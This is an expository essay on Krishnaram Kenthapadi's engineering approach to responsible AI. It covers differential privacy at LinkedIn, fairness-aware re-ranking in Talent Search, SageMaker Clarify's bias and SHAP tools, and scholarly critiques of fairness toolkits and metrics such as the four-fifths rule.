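# Krishnaram Kenthapadi's view of responsible AI as engineering practice, and its critics

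## What Kenthapadi means by building responsibility into machine learning

Responsible AI is the practice of making AI systems fair, explainable, private, robust and accountable while people build and use them. It includes ethics boards, statements of principle, law and much software. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, a computer scientist, treats it as an engineering practice. He holds that teams should build these qualities into a machine-learning system at every stage of development and operation, using tools and agreed procedures, much as they already do with security.

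Kenthapadi received his doctorate from Stanford in 2006 and then worked as a researcher at Microsoft. His home page, *Krishnaram Kenthapadi*, lists his later jobs. At LinkedIn he led the work on fairness-aware ranking of candidates in Talent Search, a product for recruiters, and on privacy in a salary product. At Amazon Web Services he led work on fairness, explainability and privacy, including SageMaker Clarify, a tool that measures bias and explains predictions. He then became chief scientist of Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring models, and his work there extended to generative AI. He is now chief scientist for clinical AI at Oracle Health. He therefore did most of his writing on responsible AI while building products for an employer, which makes it unusually concrete. During his Fiddler years, he also had a commercial interest in the subject.

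### The lifecycle and the four concerns

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. A bank might use one to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Staff first define the problem, including what counts as repaying and by when. They then collect records of old loans, train a model on them, test it on records it has not seen, deploy it to score real applicants, and monitor it for as long as it runs. Practitioners call this sequence the machine-learning lifecycle. The steps tend to repeat, because the team returns to the data when monitoring reveals problems.

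Fairness here means that the model does not unfairly disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, such as gender or age. A model can still be unfair after the attribute is deleted from its data. In *Responsible AI Is an Enterprise Imperative*, Kenthapadi gives the example of zip codes, which correlate so strongly with race and ethnicity that a model can discriminate through them without any data on race. Engineers detect this with a bias metric, a number that compares how a dataset or a model treats two groups. If the bank's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap of 15 percentage points is one such number.

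Explainability is about why the model gave the answer it did. A common kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. For example, it might show how much an applicant's income raised their score and how much a short credit history lowered it. SHAP is one method for calculating the shares. Such explanations do not always help the people who get them. In the talk *Responsible AI and ModelOps in Industry*, Kenthapadi (2022) described an experiment in which nine doctors graded 2,000 images of the retina for diabetic eye disease. When the doctors saw the model's scores with an explanation, they graded diseased eyes more accurately but healthy eyes less accurately.

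Privacy concerns what a system gives away about the individuals in its data.

Monitoring, the only item of the four on Kenthapadi's list that is an activity rather than a quality, is there because models get worse over time. The general term is drift, which means a change in live data or model behaviour compared with an earlier reference. The inputs may shift, as when the bank starts getting many more applications from one region, or the outputs may shift, as when approvals run higher than normal. The worst kind is concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. After an economic shock, for example, applicants with the same income and credit score as before may be a worse risk. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) describe a more mundane failure in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*. If a data pipeline switches a measurement from feet to yards,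 ordinary software may well crash, but a model will often keep running and make bad predictions. They also point out that a model's overall accuracy can hold steady while its accuracy for one subgroup falls, so a team that checked fairness before launch still has to keep checking.

### "Responsible AI by Design"

Kenthapadi used that phrase in the closing reflections of the 2022 talk. It echoes "privacy by design", a parallel his employer, Fiddler AI, draws deliberately. In *Responsible AI by Design*, an unsigned company post that quotes him, Fiddler notes that the software industry took decades and many breaches to accept privacy and security as design requirements, and urges machine-learning teams to be quicker.

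In the process Kenthapadi recommended, a team first identifies its product goals, brings in the right people, identifies the stakeholders and selects an approach to fairness. It then analyses and evaluates the system and mitigates the problems it finds. The process also includes auditing, transparency and continuous monitoring, with a plan for escalating problems. Work on policy and technology proceeds in parallel throughout. He also offered an informal check, the "NYT / WSJ / ProPublica test", which presumably means asking how the system would look in an investigative reporter's story.

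For the technical side he used a cycle called Model Performance Management:

| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Train | Logs the training and test data; checks them for bias and poor-quality inputs |
| Validate | Explains the model's performance; looks for slices of the data where it does badly |
| Deploy | Records live traffic; compares the current model with its proposed replacement on performance and bias |
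| Monitor | Watches performance, drift, outliers, bias and errors; sends alerts |
| Analyse | Traces a performance problem to its root cause in the prediction logs |
| Improve | Uses the findings to fill gaps in the data or the training |

Bias comes up in three of the six rows. In practice, "by design" means checking for it repeatedly, because a clean result at one stage does not carry over to the next. Kenthapadi sometimes overlooks this when writing for business readers. In the article on enterprises, he wrote that responsible AI "ensures any instance of bias is caught" before a model reaches production. If that were so, nobody would need to watch for bias afterwards, yet he concedes in the same article that biases can be hard to detect until a model is running at scale. Model Performance Management was also the name of Fiddler's product category, so his claim there that companies require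 such a product deserves the same skepticism as any vendor's claim. Companies can follow the cycle without buying one.

### The argument behind it

The following four premises are a reconstruction from Kenthapadi's papers, slides and articles. He does not set out his case as a single argument, and he might well word the premises differently.

1. Many of the harms that machine-learning systems do show up as measurable properties of data or models.
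2. A team can check each of these properties at a definite stage of the lifecycle.
3. Teams adopt checks that fit the workflow they already have.
4. Agreement among product, legal, policy and engineering staff supplies the value choices that tools cannot make.

The case for measurement is strongest when an average hides a harm. Kenthapadi opened the 2022 talk with *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial facial-analysis software made errors on 20% to 34% of darker-skinned women but on far fewer lighter-skinned men. Counting errors by group revealed the problem without any need for a theory of justice. In an interview, Fiddler AI's *Why You Need Explainable AI*, Kenthapadi concluded that companies need more than the right intent and must actively measure and mitigate bias. But the word "many" matters in the first premise. Kenthapadi (2022),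 in *Model Monitoring in Practice*, also wants teams to ask whether the people whose labour went into a dataset knew its purpose and were paid fairly, and no test on the finished model would answer either question.

Checks have definite stages mostly because the information they need becomes available at different times. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a paper that Kenthapadi co-wrote, separates metrics that need only the dataset from metrics that need a trained model's predictions. The bank can find out that women make up a tenth of its loan records before it trains anything, but it can find out that the model wrongly refuses more women than men only after training it. After launch, it can compare live values with the earlier ones.

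The premise about workflow rests on what Amazon's customers told the tool's builders. Developers described leaving their normal software to write custom code, collecting screenshots by hand for auditors, and repeating tests manually once a model was live. Hardt and colleagues concluded that users should be able to run an analysis with little or no code. The drudgery plausibly put people off, but removing it does not give them a reason to check. Shergadwala and colleagues' interviews with 13 practitioners who build or need monitoring tools suggest that many lack one. All 13 counted model performance and data drift as part of monitoring, while only five stressed such things as fairness, bias and model versions. Interviewees described fairness monitoring as "good to have" and as driven by regulation. The sample is small, but these people were already invested in monitoring, so a wider group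 would probably care less.

On value choices, Hardt and colleagues wrote that success depends on consensus among product, policy, legal, engineering and AI teams, as well as end users and communities. The steps in the 2022 talk don't specify who decides when these groups disagree. This matters more when there is more to decide, and the amount differs a lot between privacy and fairness.

### Privacy, where the engineering works best

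Suppose a company publishes statistics about its users, and a snoop wants to learn whether one particular person did something. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much that person's record can help the snoop. It requires a procedure to include enough randomness in its answers that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any answer.

Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in at most one row, and let K be the randomised procedure. K is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

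Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) is a number the designer picks. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Since the limit also holds when D and D′ swap places, a result that would come up 20% of the time without the record comes up between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time with it, and the snoop learns very little from seeing it.

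A designer can give a count this property by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. One record changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needs an average size of 1/ε, which is 1 when ε is 1 and 10 when ε is 0.1. The designer can therefore calculate in advance how much accuracy will be lost for a given level of privacy.

Kenthapadi was in this field nearly from its start. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) used the inequality above under an older name, ε-indistinguishability, and was the second paper on differential privacy, according to Kenthapadi's home page. In existing schemes for answering queries interactively, a trusted administrator had to hold everyone's raw data and add the noise. Dwork and colleagues replaced the administrator with a protocol. Each participant splits a value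 into coded shares and distributes them. The participants jointly generate the noise, also in shares, so that none of them knows it, then add everything up and reconstruct only the noisy total. The protocol works as long as fewer than a third of them cheat or fail. The paper also gives a looser version of the definition, with a small extra term δ on the right-hand side, which lets designers use bell-curve (Gaussian) noise. It also shows that when δ is zero, T queries that are each ε-indistinguishable are together Tε-indistinguishable.

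Twelve years later Kenthapadi put the idea into a product. In *PriPeARL*, Kenthapadi and Tran (2018) describe the system that LinkedIn used to report ad clicks to advertisers, broken down by attributes such as job title and company. They worried about attacks in which an advertiser targets, say, senior directors in the United States who studied at Cornell. Thousands of members fit, so the campaign looks harmless, but a given company may have exactly one, and the click count for that company shows whether that person clicked. Hiding counts below some minimum k does not help, because the advertiser can create k − 1 fake accounts that match the description, click with all of them, and see whether the count appears.

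PriPeARL adds Laplace noise to the breakdowns instead. With the textbook method, someone could average the noise away by asking the same question a hundred times, so LinkedIn's system computes the noise from the query and a secret key, which means the same question always gets the same answer. It also rounds the results and turns negative counts into zeros, because a count of −2 clicks would confuse advertisers. In tests on a month of real ad data, the average error fell below 1 once ε reached 1, and at that setting about 95% of the counts of ad views were off by 2 or less. An error of that size matters because many true counts were only 1 or 2, but advertisers see only the ten largest values for each attribute. By the time of the paper, the system had run in production for more than a year.

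The guarantee is weaker than the product's success might suggest. It hides a single action, such as one click, but not a member's whole click history. One click also enters many counts. With six demographic attributes, three lengths of time period, two account levels and ε = 1, the worst-case total ε is 6 × 3 × 2 = 36. That allows a factor of e^36, about four thousand trillion, which is too large to protect anyone. Kenthapadi and Tran acknowledge that such a bound, which assumes an attacker who sees every possible count, may not mean much in practice, and they call the system "inspired by" differential privacy. Still, they could say exactly what their mechanism had to hide, prove a bound for it, however loose, and measure how much the noise degraded the results.

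### Fairness has no such definition

Choosing ε is a value judgement about how much privacy to provide, but with fairness, people disagree about what to measure. Shergadwala and colleagues sort the competing ideas into three families. Group fairness compares outcomes or errors across groups. Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people, and so needs a measure of similarity, which is hard to find. Under counterfactual fairness, a woman should get the same decision she would have got had she been a man, but no dataset records what that decision would have been.

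Even standards of group fairness can conflict with each other. Say the bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and that 50 of the men and 20 of the women would repay. A perfect model approves those 70 people. Every applicant who would repay gets a loan regardless of gender, which meets one standard of fairness, but the model fails the standard of equal approval rates because it approves 50% of the men and 20% of the women. The bank could equalise the rates by approving 35 applicants from each group, but it would then refuse 15 men who would have repaid and lend to 15 women who would not.

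One attractive requirement is calibration, which means that a score of 70% corresponds to a 70% chance of repaying in either group. Another is balance, which means that people who repay have the same average score in either group, and likewise people who do not. Mathematicians and economists have proved that no imperfect model can meet both requirements, except in special cases such as equal repayment rates. More engineering cannot remove this conflict, so Hardt and colleagues leave the choice of metric to human judgement. A bank can automate its fairness checks only after people have decided which kind of inequality it will accept.

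## How fairness and explanation became software at LinkedIn and Amazon

LinkedIn faced such a decision with Talent Search. When a recruiter enters criteria such as job title, location and skills, the system retrieves matching members, and a model ranks them by how likely each is to lead to a successful hire. If the model has learned to favour men, women end up further down the list, where recruiters may never look. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) proposed that the top results of every search should have the same gender mix as all the members who match it. That mix is the desired distribution. If 30% of the sales associates who match a search in Anchorage are women, about 30% of the first page should be women.

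The software accepts any target. LinkedIn used the gender mix among matching members, whom the team treated as the qualified candidates. The aim was roughly equal opportunity, which gives qualified people the same chance of ranking high regardless of gender. A target based on all candidates, qualified or not, would have meant demographic parity.

### Re-ranking the list

To measure how far a list departs from its target, the team used skew. For a group g and the first k places on the list,

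Skew@k = ln(share of g in the first k places ÷ desired share of g).

Skew is zero when a group has its desired share of places and negative when it has too few. Because skew is a logarithm, a group with twice its desired share has a skew of about +0.69, and a group with half has about −0.69. MinSkew@k is the skew of the most underrepresented group.

Suppose a list has five places and the target is 60% women. The model has scored three men at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and three women at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Ranking by score puts the three men first, then two women. Women have 40% of the places, so their skew is ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or about −0.41.

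LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the ranked list one place at a time. At place k, it multiplies each group's desired share by k, then rounds down to get the group's minimum so far and up to get its maximum. If any groups are below their minimum, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups still below their maximum.

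| Place | Women required so far | Men required so far | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Man, 0.9 (best score) |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | Woman, 0.6 (women below minimum) |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Man, 0.8 (best score) |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | Woman, 0.5 (women below minimum) |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Woman, 0.4 (women below minimum) |

Women now have three of the five places and a skew of zero. The man who scored 0.7 has lost his place to a woman who scored 0.4. Whether that is unfair to him depends on how much one trusts the scores, and the algorithm cannot check them.

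DetGreedy always meets the minimums with two or three groups, provided that each has enough candidates, but it can fail with four. Suppose two groups have targets of 40% each and two have 10% each. If high scorers from the small groups take the first two places, both large groups need the third. Combining attributes soon produces four or more groups, since three gender values and three age bands make nine. The team designed another algorithm, DetConstSort, which can rearrange earlier places and provably meets every minimum. For gender alone, they chose DetGreedy because it was simple to build and kept the highest-scoring candidates in their simulations.

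They also chose post-processing, which means changing a trained model's outputs, over repairing the training data or the model. LinkedIn had many models and kept revising them, and a separate re-ranking step works with any of them. The product also applied business rules after the model ran, such as removing candidates who already worked at the recruiter's company, and those rules could upset a balance achieved earlier. Geyik and colleagues described re-ranking as a "fail-safe" that could be used alongside work on the data and the model.

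### What the 2018 test measured

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked lists to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters and lists in score order to the rest. A search counted as representative if each gender had at least its minimum at every point in the list. The share of representative searches was 33% without re-ranking and 95% with it. Average MinSkew@100 moved from −0.259 to −0.011. On natural logarithms, the worse-off gender in a typical search went from about 77% of its target share to 99%. (The starting point may have been lower. A worked example in the paper gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is correct for base 10, and on that base −0.259 means 55%.)

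These gains are close to automatic, because DetGreedy enforces the condition that the metric measures. The effect on messages was less predictable, but recruiters sent and candidates accepted about as many as before, with no statistically significant change in either number. LinkedIn then deployed re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

So representation did little or no harm to the business that the test could detect. How much it helped women is much less clear, because Geyik and colleagues reported total messages without separating those to women from those to men, and did not report hires. A recruiter who sees more women near the top might still contact the same people.

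### The pool and the labels

The target is also calculated only from members who match the search, and men and women fill in their profiles differently. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), men list more skills at a lower degree of proficiency than women do. LinkedIn's *Language Matters* reports an average gap of three skills in India and almost none in Canada. It also reports that hirers send up to 31 times more messages to members who list at least five skills. A woman who has a skill but leaves it off her profile may not match a search for it. She is then left out of both the results and the target calculation, so the list can have a skew of zero even though it omits women like her.

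LinkedIn later addressed this with "Diversity Nudges", which alert a recruiter when a search returns an unbalanced pool and suggest other skills, locations or companies to include (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). That seems a better remedy for a narrow pool than any re-ranking, though it works only if recruiters take the suggestions.

The system that Geyik and colleagues described counts candidates by "inferred gender", and LinkedIn states in *Language Matters* that it infers gender from first names. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) also labelled candidates by first name in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, and their labels agreed with labels made by hand in 95% of cases. But even a 5% error rate can distort the count of a minority group. If 5% of each gender is mislabelled in a pool of 80 men and 20 women, the system counts 23 people as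 women, and four of them, about one in six, are men. If LinkedIn calculated its fairness metrics from the same labels, as it presumably did, these mistakes would not show up in them.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how such errors affect DetConstSort. They first simulated populations with three or four racial groups and varied the accuracy of the labels from 10% to 100%. The re-ranked lists became less fair as accuracy fell, and at low accuracy some were less fair than the originals. They then took real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes, grouped people by race and gender together, and added errors at the rates of five real classifiers that work from names or faces.

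Among the chess players, the lists built on inferred labels were much less fair than the list built on accurate ones, and one was worse than no re-ranking. The classifiers had labelled some high-scoring men as women. Those men helped fill the women's quota, so actual women rose less than they should have. The equestrian lists came closer to the ideal on average, but re-ranking put Hispanic men at a disadvantage they had not had in the original order. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred attributes for fair ranking unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

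Their warning applies more to race than to LinkedIn's use of gender. Behzad and colleagues' automatic race labels agreed with human ones only 72% of the time, even with two categories, white and other. An algorithm can allow for the chance that each label is wrong, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that this makes rankings fair only on average over many searches, which they consider inadequate for hiring. LinkedIn also surveys its members, but Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of those in the US have stated their race or ethnicity. To measure fairness for the rest, LinkedIn estimates probabilities from surnames, locations and the survey answers, combines them in encrypted form with differential privacy, and discards them without labelling anyone.

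### Talent Search today

It is unclear whether LinkedIn still uses DetGreedy. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues describe a policy that separates equal treatment by the model from "product equity". By default, models that allocate opportunities must satisfy predictive parity, which is essentially calibration. Product equity covers measures to even out results, such as re-ranking to match the pool. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment by the model may preserve the status quo. The company thus took the value choice away from the engineers who build models, and the researchers consider those engineers badly placed to make it.

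Behzad and colleagues' audit provides the best recent evidence on the product. Without LinkedIn's permission, they ran 78 searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025 and recorded about 26,000 candidates. In nearly every job-specific search they analysed, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. The gap had mostly disappeared by the third or fourth page. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, average MinSkew was significantly worse at 25, 50, 75 and 100 places than LinkedIn's −0.011. Women also dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 over the following days at a rate about seven percentage points higher than men's.

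Rounding explains part of the gap in skew. If 30% of a pool are women, a page of 25 should have 7.5 of them. The closest possible page has eight, which gives men a skew of −0.029, already worse than LinkedIn's average. Behzad and colleagues corrected for this and still found women underrepresented at the very top, so the finding probably holds there. But the audit covered only 12 searches and used a cheaper version of Recruiter that hides distant members. The auditors never saw a diversity nudge, perhaps because they used this version.

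They also infer that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by gender, since the gap shrinks further down the list. This inference is weaker, because the gender mix of any list approaches that of the whole pool as the list includes more candidates. Six of the eight searches they chose for near-complete data had fewer than 170 candidates, so the top 100 places covered more than half the pool in each, and the gap would have narrowed in those searches even without re-ranking.

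### Clarify leaves the choice to the customer

LinkedIn set one target for one of its own products. Amazon launched SageMaker Clarify in December 2020 for customers as different as lenders, healthcare companies and a football league, so Hardt and colleagues offered several bias metrics. The difference in positive proportions in labels subtracts one group's share of good outcomes in the historical data from another's. Disparate impact divides one group's share of favourable predictions by another's. For a bank that approves 60% of men and 45% of women, disparate impact is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, where 1 would mean equal rates.

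Hardt and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a widely used dataset of 1,000 German credit applications, comparing applicants recorded as foreign workers with everyone else. The historical outcomes looked nearly equal, with a difference of −0.055. After they trained a model, disparate impact was 0.73, which they treated as a bias to correct before deployment.

The other published numbers show that that figure is based on little data about the comparison group. Clarify's class imbalance metric, the comparison group's share of the data minus the foreign workers' share, was −0.94. The two shares add up to 1, so the comparison group made up 3% of the data and the recorded foreign workers 97%. If a is the comparison group's approval rate and d is the foreign workers', the results give d ÷ a = 0.73 and a − d = 0.27. Substituting 0.73a for d gives 0.27a = 0.27, so a = 1, which means the model predicted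 that every member of the comparison group was creditworthy. The published results give no value for another metric, which divides by the number of refusals in each group, as expected if the comparison group had none.

Three per cent of 1,000 applications is about 30 people, or fewer if the team tested the model on only part of the data. If the model had refused five of those 30, disparate impact would have been about 0.88.

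The labels were probably the wrong way round as well. In 2019, a year before Clarify's launch, the UCI Machine Learning Repository published *South German Credit*, a corrected version of the data, with a warning that the original contained severe coding errors. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that one of these errors was reversed coding in the foreign-worker column. So the 97% were almost certainly Germans, and the 3% whom the model always approved were the foreign workers. Clarify's arithmetic was correct, but anyone who acted on the result would have tried to correct a bias against the wrong group.

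For models in use, Clarify repeats the bias check on a schedule, such as hourly. The customer sets an acceptable range for a metric. Clarify then estimates the uncertainty in the live value with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the live data, with replacement, and recalculating the metric for each. It sends an alert only if the 95% interval lies wholly outside the acceptable range. This prevents many false alarms, but small groups remain a problem. A small group usually gives a wide interval, so Clarify may miss a real bias. In a case like the German one, the interval would instead be too narrow, because every sample from a group with no refusals also has no refusals.

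### SHAP and its alerts

Clarify explains predictions with SHAP, which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are its prediction. Suppose an applicant's credit score rises by 20 points when the model uses only income, by 10 when it uses only credit history, and by 40 when it uses both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 25. Credit history's share, calculated the same way, is 15, and the two shares add up to the full 40.

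With more inputs, the calculation has to cover every combination of them. Fifty inputs have 2^50 combinations, about a thousand trillion, so Clarify uses an approximation called KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works on almost any model, but it is slow. On one machine, Hardt and colleagues needed more than 13 hours to explain 100,000 predictions, although using more machines cut the time sharply.

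The German football league used Clarify on a model that estimates the chance that a shot becomes a goal. Across all shots, angle and distance mattered most. The model estimated an 18% chance for one goal by Jadon Sancho, who had run clear of the defence. This was about double the average, and SHAP attributed much of it to the lack of pressure from defenders. The lender Zopa passes the inputs with the highest SHAP values to the staff who review suspected fraud. In both cases SHAP explains the model's output, which may still be wrong about the player or the applicant.

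Clarify also sends an alert when the ranking of inputs by importance changes too much. It adds up the inputs' original importance scores in their new order, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the total by the same sum for the original order. The result, called nDCG, is 1 if the order has not changed, and a value below 0.90 triggers an alert. For three inputs with importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, swapping the first two gives 0.87, which triggers an alert, while swapping the last two gives 0.97, which does not. Because only a change in order can lower nDCG, an input such as a zip code could become far more influential without triggering an alert if it did not move up the ranking.

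### Who used it, and whether it helped

In the first few months after launch, 36% of Clarify jobs measured bias and 64% explained predictions. Monitoring of live models accounted for 42% of all jobs, which Hardt and colleagues took as a sign that customers had reached a mature stage. They may be right, but a job is one run of the software, and a single model monitored hourly produces about 720 jobs a month, so the figures don't measure how many teams were monitoring their models.

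Autopilot, an Amazon service that builds models automatically and runs Clarify as part of the process, accounted for 54% of the explanation jobs. If that percentage covers the same period as the others, explanation jobs from all other sources made up about 29% of all Clarify jobs, less than the 36% that were for bias. Autopilot's share fits Kenthapadi's premise that teams adopt checks that suit their existing workflow. It also means that Clarify produced a large share of the explanations without anyone asking for them, and some may never have been read. These figures are from the launch period, so they don't show how customers use Clarify now.

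Hardt and colleagues measured running times, costs and failure rates, and collected customers' comments on usability. They did not test whether explanations improved people's decisions, although they noted a growing concern that users trust explanations too much. The retinal study gives some support to that concern, because explanations helped doctors assess diseased eyes but made them worse at assessing healthy ones. If fraud reviewers react the same way to a list of suspicious inputs, Clarify could help Zopa catch more fraud but also make its staff more likely to reject honest applicants. A count of completed jobs would not measure either effect.

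## What fairness scholars object to in toolkits

Even if Clarify's explanations did improve decisions, a company that relied on them might neglect other work that fairness requires. Several scholars have this worry about toolkits in general, meaning packaged code, instructions or exercises that are supposed to help people do AI ethics work. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined 27 of them. Kenthapadi helped make two toolkits: SageMaker Clarify and the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit, which is open-source code for measuring bias in large datasets and in models' predictions.

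In May and June 2021, the three researchers searched Google as a practitioner might, using phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit", and followed references in earlier research. They found 57 candidates and dropped 30, including some made for classrooms, some unrelated to AI and some that few people seemed to use. Each researcher read a third of the remaining 27 and noted whom the toolkit was for, what work it involved and what its makers assumed about the user's workplace. They then sorted the notes into themes together. Because they read documentation rather than watching people work, they could show what help the toolkits offer but not how teams use it. They chose the 27 for variety and do not treat them as representative.

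### Technical help for a social problem

Some of the makers described fairness as sociotechnical, meaning that it depends on people, organisations and rules as well as software, but most of what they supplied was for technical staff working on models. Wong and colleagues cite Clarify because Amazon presents it as a way to measure bias at each stage of the machine-learning lifecycle, and the LinkedIn toolkit because it works inside Spark, a system for processing large datasets. Kenthapadi sees this fit with existing workflows as a strength because it gets people to run the checks. Wong and colleagues object that designers, experts in the field and people affected by a model cannot easily take part in work that happens inside a data scientist's software.

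Many toolkit makers told teams to consult outsiders but gave little guidance on how. Microsoft's Community Jury guide recommended a "neutral" user researcher without explaining what would make one neutral. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, written for governments, recommended engaging communities on equal terms and taking account of power, but included no method for either. A bank that followed such advice would know to talk to rejected applicants, but not how to find them or what to do if they objected to the whole model.

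The toolkits had even less on power inside companies. Only one of the 27, the Design Ethically Toolkit, had material on workplace organising. IDEO, a design firm, says in its set of cards that every team member should be empowered to pause a project that does not feel human-centred. A card cannot give a junior engineer that power, and Wong and colleagues cite earlier research which found that pressure to ship products quickly discouraged staff from raising concerns.

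Wong and colleagues criticise toolkits as a genre and do not name Kenthapadi. They say they are not calling for toolkits to be abandoned. They want makers to add methods for identifying the people a system affects, explaining fairness metrics to non-specialists and mapping who holds power in an organisation. They also want toolkits to support collective action, including unions and walkouts, which Amazon is unlikely to build into Clarify. That may be why they also propose developing alternatives to toolkits, citing the zine *A People's Guide to AI* as one example.

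### The abstraction traps

Much of this criticism goes back to *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Programmers learn to treat a component as a black box, defined by its inputs and outputs, so that they can reuse it without thinking about its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and software that decides, for example, who stays in jail before trial, and not of any single component. They describe five "traps" for developers who forget this.

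Developers fall into the framing trap when they define the system too narrowly. Many American courts use software that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, but a judge decides whom to release. Suppose the software recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups. If a judge follows every recommendation for one group but overrules a fifth of the release recommendations for the other, the actual release rates are 70% and 56%, even though the software treated the groups equally by this measure. LinkedIn's 2018 test was similarly narrow, because it measured who appeared on the list and not whom recruiters contacted.

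The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. Selbst and colleagues compare this to a development project in West Africa for which French engineers designed light bulbs and generators. The equipment failed, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

Developers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the whole of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so a metric based only on outcomes cannot distinguish them. People also keep arguing about what fairness requires and change their laws as a result, but a definition written into code stays the same until someone rewrites it.

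A new tool can also change how people behave, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and defendants may lie on the questionnaire used to calculate it. If a sentencing tool predicts only reoffending, courts may give less weight to rehabilitation.

Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technological. A court system that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence, without using risk scores.

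Selbst and colleagues advise developers to work through the traps in reverse, so the first decision is whether to build anything. Kenthapadi's process starts later, with a team that already has a product and is identifying its goals. A team could still decide to stop, but he lists no step for that decision.

Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that a model of every person and institution around a court would be too complicated to use, so they ask developers to include at least one social element, such as the judge. That seems a reasonable compromise, but they argue for it without testing it, and they have no evidence that teams who follow the advice build fairer systems.

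### How a guideline became a metric

The four-fifths rule shows how an idea can lose its meaning as it moves. It comes from US employment guidelines of 1978. If an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, regulators may treat the gap as a warning sign. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced how computer scientists turned this into a general test of fairness. In the new version, a dataset has "disparate impact" if

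Pr(favourable outcome | minority group) ÷ Pr(favourable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8.

Clarify labels its ratio of approval rates "disparate impact", which is also the name of a body of US law on practices that disadvantage a protected group without any intent to discriminate.

One change was in the comparison group. The guideline compares each group's approval rate with the highest group's rate, while the metric compares it with the majority's. Suppose a bank approves 60% of the majority group, 80% of one minority and 50% of another. Under the guideline, the second minority's ratio is 50 ÷ 80, or 0.63, which is below four-fifths. Under the metric, it is 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83, so the bank passes.

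The metric also depends on which outcome counts as favourable. That is obvious in hiring, but suppose fraud software clears 90% of one group's transactions and 75% of another's. The ratio of clearances is 0.83, which passes, yet the software flags the second group two and a half times as often. The formula doesn't determine which comparison matters, so someone has to decide.

Even the original four-fifths rule is not enough to decide a court case. Watkins and colleagues explain that a claimant needs statistical evidence of a disparity, and courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths ratio. The ratio ignores sample size: approving three of four women and all four men gives 0.75, and so does approving 30,000 of 40,000 women and all 40,000 men. The claimant must also choose the right comparison population. In a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn, that might be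 Brooklyn residents or all New York City residents, and some claims have failed because the population was too broad. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary to the business. In lending, regulators may want evidence that any less discriminatory model would work noticeably worse.

Selbst and colleagues use the same rule to illustrate the formalism trap, because the ratio is only the first step of a legal procedure. Two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the 2015 paper that turned the rule into a metric.

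The ratio is still useful for spotting possible problems. Regulators with few resources use the original rule this way, and a company can do the same with Clarify's ratio. But a pass does not prove fairness or legal compliance.

### Who decides when people disagree

Kenthapadi and his critics largely agree about formalism, and his technical papers do not make that mistake. In one of them, Hardt and colleagues leave the choice of metric to people and call for consensus among staff, end users and communities.

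The reply is much weaker on power, because it calls for consensus without giving a procedure for reaching it. The bank, for example, could equalise approval rates only by turning away some men who would have repaid. A community group might want equal rates, while the risk department wants the fewest defaults and the lawyers want whatever is easiest to defend. If they cannot agree, the bank will presumably launch the model that its executives prefer, since the executives control the launch. The community group is nominally a party to the consensus but has no vote or veto.

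Amazon could not fix this by adding a feature to Clarify, because only its customers can decide who has the final say. LinkedIn made part of that decision when it took the choice of fairness standard away from the engineers who build its models. This changed who had authority within the company, which is easier than sharing authority with people outside it.

### What happens inside companies

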